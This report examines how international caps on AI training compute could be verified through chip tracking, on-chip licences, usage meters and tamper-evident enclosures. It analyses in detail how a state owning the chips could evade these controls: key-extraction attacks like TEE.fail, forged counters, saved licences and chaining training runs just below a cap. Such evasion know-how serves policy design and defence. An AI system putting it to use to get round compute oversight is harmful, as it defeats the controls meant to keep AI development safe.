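# Verifying hardware limits on AI computing over the long term: evasion and unregulated chips

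## What is a hardware limit on AI computing, and what has to be verified?

A hardware limit on AI computing is a rule that caps how much computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system, enforced by controlling the necessary computer chips. In training, a model learns from data. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Most proposals for such limits are for international agreements. Their proponents fear that sufficiently capable AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control, and they doubt that governments will hold back if they suspect their rivals of continuing. A limit between rivals therefore needs verification, a way for each side to check that the others comply.

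No such international limit is in force. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these rules relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check, and that the international proposals are still concepts or in early negotiation.

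### Why chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for governing computing power. Large clusters of AI chips are easy to notice. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, but anyone can copy a published algorithm (the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s). Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and very few companies can make AI chips.

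Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A more awkward problem, they concede, is that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating.

The supply chain for AI chips starts with a designer such as Nvidia. A factory called a fab then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three significant makers of HBM.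 Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC controls nearly all of the relevant packaging capacity.

Memory and packaging were the scarce inputs to AI chips in 2025. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. So a country that can make good processors must also build memory and packaging industries before it can produce many AI chips, which matters for China's efforts to make its own.

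### How much computing is too much

The total calculation used to make a model is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone.

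A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a rule forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. It stands in for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, and once the model is trained it may be too late. The amount of computing can be estimated in advance, although MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research calls training compute an imperfect proxy.

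*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). In the table, "oversight" means monitoring in the MIRI draft and licensing in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

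| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed banned above | Oversight of training from | Oversight of speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none given | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
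| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, so their limit is less firm than it looks in the entry here.

The training bans set thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. (They assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format but spend half their time idle, and these two adjustments cancel.) At the same rate, 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly four months. Reaching 10²⁷ in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, and a cluster that large is a major industrial site. Whether anyone can verify a limit on AI computing depends heavily on which of these clusters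 inspectors have to find.

Some existing models were also trained with more compute than a low threshold would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the MIRI cap, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft therefore adds a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

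### Three tasks for the inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that must show it is complying, and the Verifier is the party that checks. Under a treaty, a government would usually be the Prover for all the companies on its territory. As *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes, it may also be a Verifier. China, for example, would have to show the United States that it is complying while also inspecting the United States.

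Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the rule must be under control, and they derive three tasks from it:

- watching known chips, so that no monitored facility breaks the rule;
- tracking new chips, so that everything the fabs turn out goes into monitored facilities;
- finding hidden chips, which already exist somewhere outside those facilities.

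Tracking new chips successfully makes the search for hidden ones much easier. If every new chip is supervised from the fab to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow. The Verifier then needs to search for that stock only once, when the agreement begins, instead of searching continually for new chips that have leaked.

Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors inside data centres, while only two would control exports of chip-making equipment. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. They are more confident about the other two tasks because each has a blunt fallback: cutting the power to a monitored facility, or stopping production at the fabs.

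The argument depends heavily on those fallbacks, which work only for someone whom the staff on site will obey. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If the state that owns the facility is breaking the rule, a foreign inspector can ask the staff to cut the power but cannot make them do it.

Baker and colleagues instead divide the problem into declared computing, which the Prover has reported to the Verifier, and undeclared computing, which it has not. Under this division, the Prover can cheat in four ways. It can lie about what a declared job was, describe a job truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rule, run an undeclared job on declared chips, or use chips that it never declared.

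The two schemes fit together. Lying about a job, disguising a forbidden job as a permitted one and running a secret job on declared chips are all possible when the Verifier fails to monitor known chips properly. An undeclared cluster means that the Verifier either lost track of new chips or never found old ones. Even a Verifier who has checked every declared job at a site knows nothing about the hours for which nobody declared a job, so somebody has to account for the site's whole capacity.

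Baker and colleagues judge a verification regime by its weakest check, because a sensible cheater would pick the easiest route. Strong controls on known chips do little good if a hidden cluster of the same power would go unnoticed. This rule of thumb can fail if a Prover combines small violations of several kinds, none large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

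They also limit their optimism to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which they think states could eventually become confident about. By the arithmetic above, that means roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is below that range, and 16 H100s are far below it.

### Who is cheating, and do they care who knows?

A check that stops one kind of cheater may do nothing against another. Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. For hardware limits, the useful cases to distinguish are a smuggler, a company and a state that owns the chips.

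A smuggler has to obtain chips through middlemen and keep them running unnoticed, probably without a laboratory that can take one apart. A company may have thousands of chips and excellent engineers, but its government can send in the police, read its electricity records and protect whistleblowers. A state that owns the chips answers to no higher authority, so it can refuse overflights, withhold utility records, punish whistleblowers and order its best chip engineers to help.

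The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the security features in commercial chips are not generally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware (CNAS, 2024). A state that owns the chips is such an attacker, with unlimited physical access. A device's success against smugglers is therefore little evidence of how it would perform in a government data centre.

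Evasion can be covert, meaning the violator hides it, or open, such as expelling the inspectors and immediately starting a forbidden training run. CNAS similarly distinguishes covertly from openly adversarial settings, and adds a milder one in which users have little reason to attack the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the forbidden project.

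The distinction determines what a protective device has to do. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-resistant device is hard to open without destroying its function. A broken seal may be enough to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, and Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. But it won't deter a state that has stopped hiding. Ansari's standard therefore depends on exposure hurting a state more than the forbidden computing helps it, which is a political question as much as an engineering one.

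### What the years add

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so a check that works when the agreement is signed must keep working as circumstances change.

An owner who wants to evade the limit can spend ten years and any number of spare chips looking for a weakness, and nobody can redesign a chip's circuits once it is installed. A weakness found in one chip may well apply to every chip of the same design. Software updates could fix some of these weaknesses, but Scher and colleagues observe that an owner could decline to install them.

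Aging hardware both helps and hinders the Verifier. A hidden stock shrinks as its chips fail, and falls behind newer designs. But the Verifier's sensors and seals also wear out, and someone hiding a chip can claim that it broke and was thrown away. The MIRI draft therefore treats a dead chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold protects less each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of about a threefold reduction per year. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues want a much longer halt, so they propose restricting research on algorithms as well. Verification would then also have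 to cover thousands of researchers.

Building new factories is the slowest change. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. They expect secret factories to become feasible if dangerous AI work comes to need fewer and simpler chips.

The checks would also take years to put in place. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. For meters built into the chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, and then another four years before enough chips carry them. Ansari expects the supply chain to stay concentrated for about the same length of time. If both estimates are right, the strongest checks would reach most chips at around the time when chipmaking was no longer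 concentrated in a few manufacturers who could be made to install them.

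## How could a chip limit its own use?

A chip could be built to work only while somebody keeps renewing its licence. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. A treaty can't rely on sending chips a signal to stop, because the owner controls every cable into the building and can block the signal.

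Much of the early work on this idea was for US export controls, where the aim was to make smuggled chips useless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still presents on-chip licensing as a supplement to those controls. It says licensing should reduce the number of working smuggled chips but would not be perfectly secure. A treaty between rival states has stricter requirements, because the lock has to work against a government and both sides have to accept whoever issues the licences.

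### Keys, secure boot and attestation

The designs depend mostly on digital signatures. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

An AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. With secure boot, the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and it won't start if the check fails. The owner might still load an old signed version from before the manufacturer added any licence check. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. The chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter.

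Attestation lets an outsider confirm a chip's identity and what firmware it runs. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. The chip uses its private key to sign a short report about itself, and the outsider checks the signature against the list.

Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key, secure boot and attestation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that similar features keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google check its data-centre chips remotely. Using these features against the chip's owner would be unusual.

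### Offline licences

CNAS and the research organisation RAND proposed licences of this kind in January 2024. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that is a week of continuous use. The chip then goes through four steps:

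1. It checks the signature using the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware and so has the protection of secure boot.
2. It checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
3. It records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. It counts the meter down and stops at zero until it receives another valid licence.

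The licence is "offline" because the file can travel by any route, including email or a memory stick. A military data centre could therefore stay disconnected from the internet.

Checking the licence number depends on memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Otherwise the owner could restore the memory to an earlier state and reuse one licence indefinitely. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this secure memory, so Petrie proposes an alternative that doesn't need it. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number, and the regulator signs that request. An old licence fails because it was signed for a different number. However, the regulator has to reply after every restart.

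The meter is crude because it counts clock cycles, which don't show whether the chip is training a model or simulating the weather. Petrie accepted this to keep the design simple, and estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop, a sturdier version would take six, and deployment would be possible within a year. Intel has already sold a product that unlocks processor features by licence. But two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari judged that licensing able to withstand attack by a state still needed research and development.

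### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

An attacker who gets past the signature check in a firmware lock may gain full use of the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across the chip instead.

The design adds thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. The block generates its own random number, and someone must supply a signed licence for that number. When the power comes on, the block has an allowance of zero operations. Each valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around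 them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The blocks store only a public key, so the main design has no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie would mix in other kinds of block in case somebody breaks the signature method. One kind uses no cryptography and instead compares part of the licence with a long secret that the factory wrote into the block.

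Designers have to include these circuits before a chip is manufactured, because nobody can add them afterward. Auditors would then have to check the layout for ways to bypass the circuits, and cut open and photograph a sample of the finished chips. Petrie mainly aims to guard against a secret billion-dollar effort by a non-state group, and treats a government with physical access as the more ambitious case.

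### Metering and workload certificates

A licence controls whether a chip runs. But most numerical caps in the treaty proposals apply to the total computing that goes into a single model, which no chip can measure on its own because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips.

The H100 has counters for its own operations, memory use and network traffic. They are the cheapest basis for a meter, but Ansari considers them the easiest for a determined owner to defeat, because their designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

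Adding up the counts from different chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip keeps only a running total, A adds B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, solve this by having every chip keep a separate count for each chip that contributed to its data. The list of counts travels with the data, and the receiving chip keeps the higher of its own and the incoming count for each contributor. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

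A finished model leaves the cluster with a signed certificate, which Petrie and colleagues call a receipt. The chips can combine receipts into a statement as simple as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP", which reveals nothing to a rival about the developer's methods. Receipts could also cover idle time, which would let the Verifier account for a site's whole capacity and rule out a secret run on its declared chips.

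An obvious way to cheat is to stop training just below the cap, save the half-trained model, and load it again as though it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor certify incoming data, or delaying all outside data. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, they calculate that someone chaining runs this way would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. That might be enough for a short pause, but a halt meant to last decades would also need the auditor.

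A developer might also train several smaller models separately and then combine them into one system, in which case the chips would detect only the separate models. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and would set the limits lower to account for such systems.

Some companies already produce workload records in software. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, to sign a record of the code and data that went into a job. In early 2025, Nvidia's version covered only a single server. The owner can also run jobs outside the protected area, so these records cover only the jobs the owner chooses to show.

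### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, uses a separate "guarantee processor" to check that an AI chip's use follows set rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip, and sensors detect attempts to open it. The enclosure can respond by erasing the secret keys or permanently disabling the chip, for example by burning out microscopic fuses. In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, several states would jointly decide the rules.

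In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip. The processor also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. They estimate that encrypting an H100's ordinary network traffic would take the equivalent of 0.5% of its computing power, and that encrypting the faster links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%.

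To check a rule, the guarantee processor first needs an accurate record of the work. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or sending the result to another chip. The guarantee processor then recalculates a random part of the answer and checks that it matches. It could do this with roughly 1/192 of the power of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The volume of records is a bigger difficulty. A cluster of 100,000 chips would generate about a gigabyte of records every second and would have to summarise them as it went. Petrie and Aarne say this logging still requires significant research.

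FlexHEG is flexible because signed updates can change the rules. An owner who disliked a new rule could decline the update, so each renewal of the operating licence also specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. With three-month licences, the owner could still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

A computer must also be able to test the rule. For example, a chip cannot test whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. This requirement is less of a problem for a hardware limit than for most other uses of FlexHEG, because a limit on FLOP is already a number.

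### How long until most chips carry a lock?

The table combines estimates from Petrie, from Petrie and Aarne, and from CNAS. The estimate for off-switches is inferred from the one for FlexHEG, since both would have to go into a new chip.

| Design | What exists now | What needs new hardware | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation on chips such as the H100 | Only the stronger version | About 1 year for firmware; 2–4 years until new chips carry the hardware version |
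| Embedded off-switches | A published design using standard circuits | The AI chip itself | Probably 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |
| Metering and certificates | Debugging counters; signed records from a single server | A meter that resists tampering | 1.5–4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that uses power measurements | A network card and enclosure, or a new AI chip | 2–4 years if fitted to existing chips; 3.7–7.9 years if built in |

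The range of 3.7 to 7.9 years adds two estimates. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, counted from when they begin work in earnest. They then use figures from Epoch AI to estimate that newer chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones useless for frontier development.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for a strict treaty. Old chips lose their importance quickly only because the total stock of computing grows so fast, and a treaty that limited computing would presumably slow that growth. The estimate also counts a chip as displaced once it no longer matters at the frontier, but a hundred old H100s would still be enough to break the lowest proposed cap. Under a cap that low, the parties would have to modify unlocked chips or take them out of use rather than wait for them to become obsolete.

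For chips already in use, Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to replace is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make one without redesigning the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a $10 million to $100 million project to develop one, though data-centre operators would still have to cooperate in installing it. Chip makers may have their own reason to help. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that governments might let chip makers sell to more countries if the chips could show how their owners were using them.

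### A 90-day licence on 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s at a declared site. The authority has signed a separate licence file for each chip, allowing 90 days of continuous use, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ clock cycles. On day 30, inspectors report a forbidden training run, and the authority decides not to renew the licences.

For the next 60 days the chips work normally. At the rate Scher and colleagues use for an H100, the chips can perform another 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This is half of the highest cap in the treaty proposals and 500 times the lowest. A cluster of this size would pass the lowest cap in under three hours. A 90-day licence can stop a long programme of forbidden work, but enforcing a low cap on individual training runs would also require metering.

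The chips stop on day 90, along with any permitted work running on them. RAND's version of the licence instead slows an expired chip to 1% of its normal performance. But 100,000 H100s at 1% have the same total computing power as 1,000 at full speed. If they could still work together, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

The owner may also have saved some licences. Petrie's meter counts cycles rather than days, so if half the chips had been switched off with their licence files unused, those 50,000 chips would still have 90 days of work left on day 90. To prevent this, the authority could require an attestation that each chip had used up its last licence before it signed a new one. A secure clock inside the chip would also prevent it by ending the licence on a fixed date.

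Licences tied to a fresh random number are harder to save for later, because they become useless when the chip restarts. But honest owners would lose their licences this way too. With embedded off-switches, a brief power cut on day 5 would cancel the remaining 85 days of licensed use and leave all 100,000 chips idle until the authority replied. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, the authority would have to sign a billion random numbers. A computer could do that if the site could still reach it. Petrie's backup channels include satellite links and couriers carrying storage devices.

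Shorter licences would reduce the 60 days of leftover use but leave the owner less time to deal with a lost connection or a dispute. For sites that handle secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest a one-way data link, which would let frequent renewals in without letting any information out.

### Who holds the keys?

Whoever holds the licence key can shut down the chips by refusing to sign licences. Petrie argues that the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customers happy, shouldn't hold this key. But the manufacturer has the key that signs firmware, and could use it to approve a version with no licence check. A thief or a dishonest employee could do the same, and a government could presumably order a company on its territory to do it.

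Embedded off-switches avoid this weakness because the authority's public key is part of the circuit, but nobody can replace that key later. If someone stole the private key, they could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy of it, the chips would never work again. Petrie's precautions include backups in several places and a different key for each batch of chips.

Deliberate abuse is harder to guard against. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because it would give whoever controlled it a power over other countries that many states would find unacceptable. In a crisis, a government with sole control of the licence key could shut down a rival's chips for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

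The usual reply is to divide the power to sign, so that a chip needs valid signatures from a minimum number of key-holders, such as three out of five governments. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that shutting down a chip would require all of them to refuse. This protects well against sabotage, but it would let each of those states license its own violations. Requiring every state to sign would prevent that, but any one of them could then shut down everyone else's chips by withholding its signature.

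A majority rule is a reasonable compromise when there are many signatories, but with only two rival blocs, a majority requires both. The blocs could add a neutral third key-holder, but Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG because they think it would be extremely difficult to find an institution that all the major powers trust.

Aarne and Petrie see some value in a mutual veto. They expect that states would rarely use it, and that a country falling behind in AI could threaten to use it to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. To limit the damage from a refusal, they would let chips without a licence continue some basic work, such as running approved models or operating in small clusters. But nobody could reliably force an owner to update these permissions, so a loophole in them might last as long as the chip. The clusters would also have to be very small under the MIRI draft,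 which starts monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents.

Each side would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a state might well fear a similar hidden flaw in a rival's guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie recommend open designs. If that isn't enough, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would run only when the two agreed. Either bloc could then sabotage the chip by making its processor disagree. Adding a third processor and using a majority vote would help, but the blocs would have to agree on who should make the third processor.

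Ansari found no prototype of multi-party approval for training runs, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. Aarne and Petrie themselves think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported on their use than if they enforced rules. If chips enforced rules and one state secretly learned to bypass the limits, its rivals would still be bound by theirs, and it could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw. Under a reporting agreement, the other states could restart their own programmes as soon as they detected the breach. But they could not shut down chips that disappeared from monitored sites, which would keep working for whoever had them.

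## How long would on-chip locks hold against a state that owns the chips?

Nobody has built an AI chip lock meant to resist a state, so nobody knows from experience how long one would last. The nearest evidence comes from secure boot and from confidential computing, which cloud companies already sell. Confidential computing runs a customer's work in a protected area of the processor, so even the company operating the machine can't read or alter it. Like many of the proposed locks and meters, it depends on signed firmware, attestation and a secret key in the chip, and researchers have been attacking it for years.

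### What each kind of attacker can do

Ansari asks what protection would be enough against commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states.

Commercial actors mostly want to avoid fees or reporting, and would realistically attack software. Security features like those already in the H100, such as secure boot, should stop these attacks if properly enforced.

Non-state groups with money can also attack a few chips physically, using equipment that anyone can buy. To resist them, a chip needs countermeasures within its security circuits or a hardened enclosure around them. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small off-switch blocks have room for the countermeasures that smartcards and payment terminals carry. The chip seems to have enough space for larger blocks, since doubling the size of all 10,000 would still use only about 1% of an H100. The extra power and design work may be harder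 to provide. A FlexHEG-type enclosure has an advantage here because its designers can concentrate their defences on one perimeter.

States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits. Ansari doesn't expect any protection to keep them out, so he would settle for tamper evidence. Like Petrie, he worries about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could put a hidden weakness in a whole production run. He worries less about laboratory work on finished chips, because editing thousands of them one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state.

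That argument covers only attacks that a state must repeat in full on every chip. A laboratory might instead take 50 chips apart to learn how to defeat the locks on the other 99,950 without opening them.

### The record so far

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips: a mixed track record, weak security practice, trade-offs with performance, untrusted suppliers, hostile surroundings, and flaws that nobody can fix after manufacture. They treat the first two as current or historical problems and the other four as inherent.

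In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology. (The root of trust is the part of a chip that all its other security checks rely on.) Not every vulnerability can be exploited, and the companies have presumably fixed many of the 55, so the count doesn't show how often these features fail in practice.

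As an encouraging example, Baker and colleagues also note that the publicly known ways around an iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have missed several years of updates. But a state trying to escape a treaty, unlike most iPhone owners, would not want the updates.

Two more recent results are worse for on-chip verification. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. It extracts the keys that the processors use to sign attestations, using equipment that costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on attestation from one of these processors, so the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, as SecurityWeek reported. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, had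 already warned that combining the two technologies gives attackers more points to attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a second result, in which researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors.

These results suggest roughly how long such protection lasts. AMD began selling Milan in 2021, about five years before that paper. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon 6, which Intel began selling only in 2024, among the affected processors. Both protections may have failed earlier, because a state that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

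Neither result broke a licence lock, so this evidence is indirect. Stolen attestation keys would let an owner forge meter readings and workload certificates. But offline licences and embedded off-switches rely mainly on public keys rather than secrets in the chip, so an attacker would need another way to defeat them.

### Features built to protect the owner

Chip companies designed confidential computing to protect a customer's data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats Nvidia aims to stop, but places "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Intel and AMD responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix.

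This is a reasonable position for a cloud business. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in a closely guarded data centre are harder to attack physically. Under a treaty, however, the guards would work for the state that wants to break the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could install tamper-evident cameras, which would at least make it harder to work on the machines unnoticed.

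*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the server can also reset, forge or suppress the H100's usage counters.

Nvidia's confidential computing covers up to eight Hopper or Blackwell chips at once, and *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a version for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. This brings signed workload records closer to the scale of a real training run, but covering more chips doesn't by itself make any of them harder for their owner to attack.

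Companies could do more to find weaknesses before a state does. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. At the time, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000. A government could easily pay more for the same information. Several of the experts also recommended putting security functions in their own region of the chip, whereas Nvidia's chips handle them on a processor that also does other work.

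Better security can also make a chip slower or delay its release. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security. Memory protection may be an example. According to *TEE Anchor*, an older Intel technology for consumer machines resisted attacks like TEE.fail, but current server processors use a weaker scheme, probably because the stronger one would be too slow for a server's much larger memory.

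A treaty could help with these commercial problems, since governments could pay for testing and require slower, safer designs. Getting rivals to trust each other's suppliers would be harder. The United States would be unlikely to accept Huawei's assurance that its chips are secure, and would want to audit the design and a sample of the chips itself.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Flaws in a chip's circuits are permanent, and so are some flaws in its firmware, because part of the start-up code is fixed in read-only memory at the factory. *TEE Anchor* concludes that properly fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail requires a change to the processor's hardware. The researchers who found the weakness recommend software countermeasures in the meantime, which The Hacker News reports are likely to be expensive.

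Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They chose 4 million because Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips of all kinds in 2023. The $120 billion therefore covers roughly one year of Nvidia's output at an old price, and excludes installation and lost working time. At the same price, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion.

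A cheaper response is to revoke the affected chips' keys, so that the Verifier no longer trusts anything they sign. The chips would still work for their owner, so the Verifier would need another way to monitor them.

### One chip at a time, or all at once

The damage from breaking one chip's lock depends largely on whether the attacker can reuse the method on other chips. A flaw in the design can be exploited on every chip that shares it. A secret key shared by a whole generation of chips is as dangerous, because extracting it from one chip compromises them all. If each chip has its own key, extracting one doesn't reveal the others, so the attacker has to start again with the next chip.

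AMD's Milan processors do have individual secrets. But the attack on them needs only software, so an attacker could presumably repeat it on many processors with little effort. Individual keys limit the damage only if extracting each one takes substantial work.

Redundancy has a similar weakness, because ten thousand copies of a faulty circuit all have the same fault. Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of security block therefore matters more than the number of blocks.

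To compare the costs, suppose that a state wants to unlock 100,000 H100s. There is no published price for either kind of attack, so these figures are only assumptions:

- Unlocking a chip individually takes $10,000 of laboratory work and ruins one chip in ten, at $30,000 each. The state has 100 teams, and each handles one chip per working day.
- A reusable break costs $200 million to discover and $100 per chip to apply.

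| | Individual attacks | Reusable break |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 chips | $1.3 million | About $200 million |
| First 100,000 chips | $1.3 billion | $210 million |
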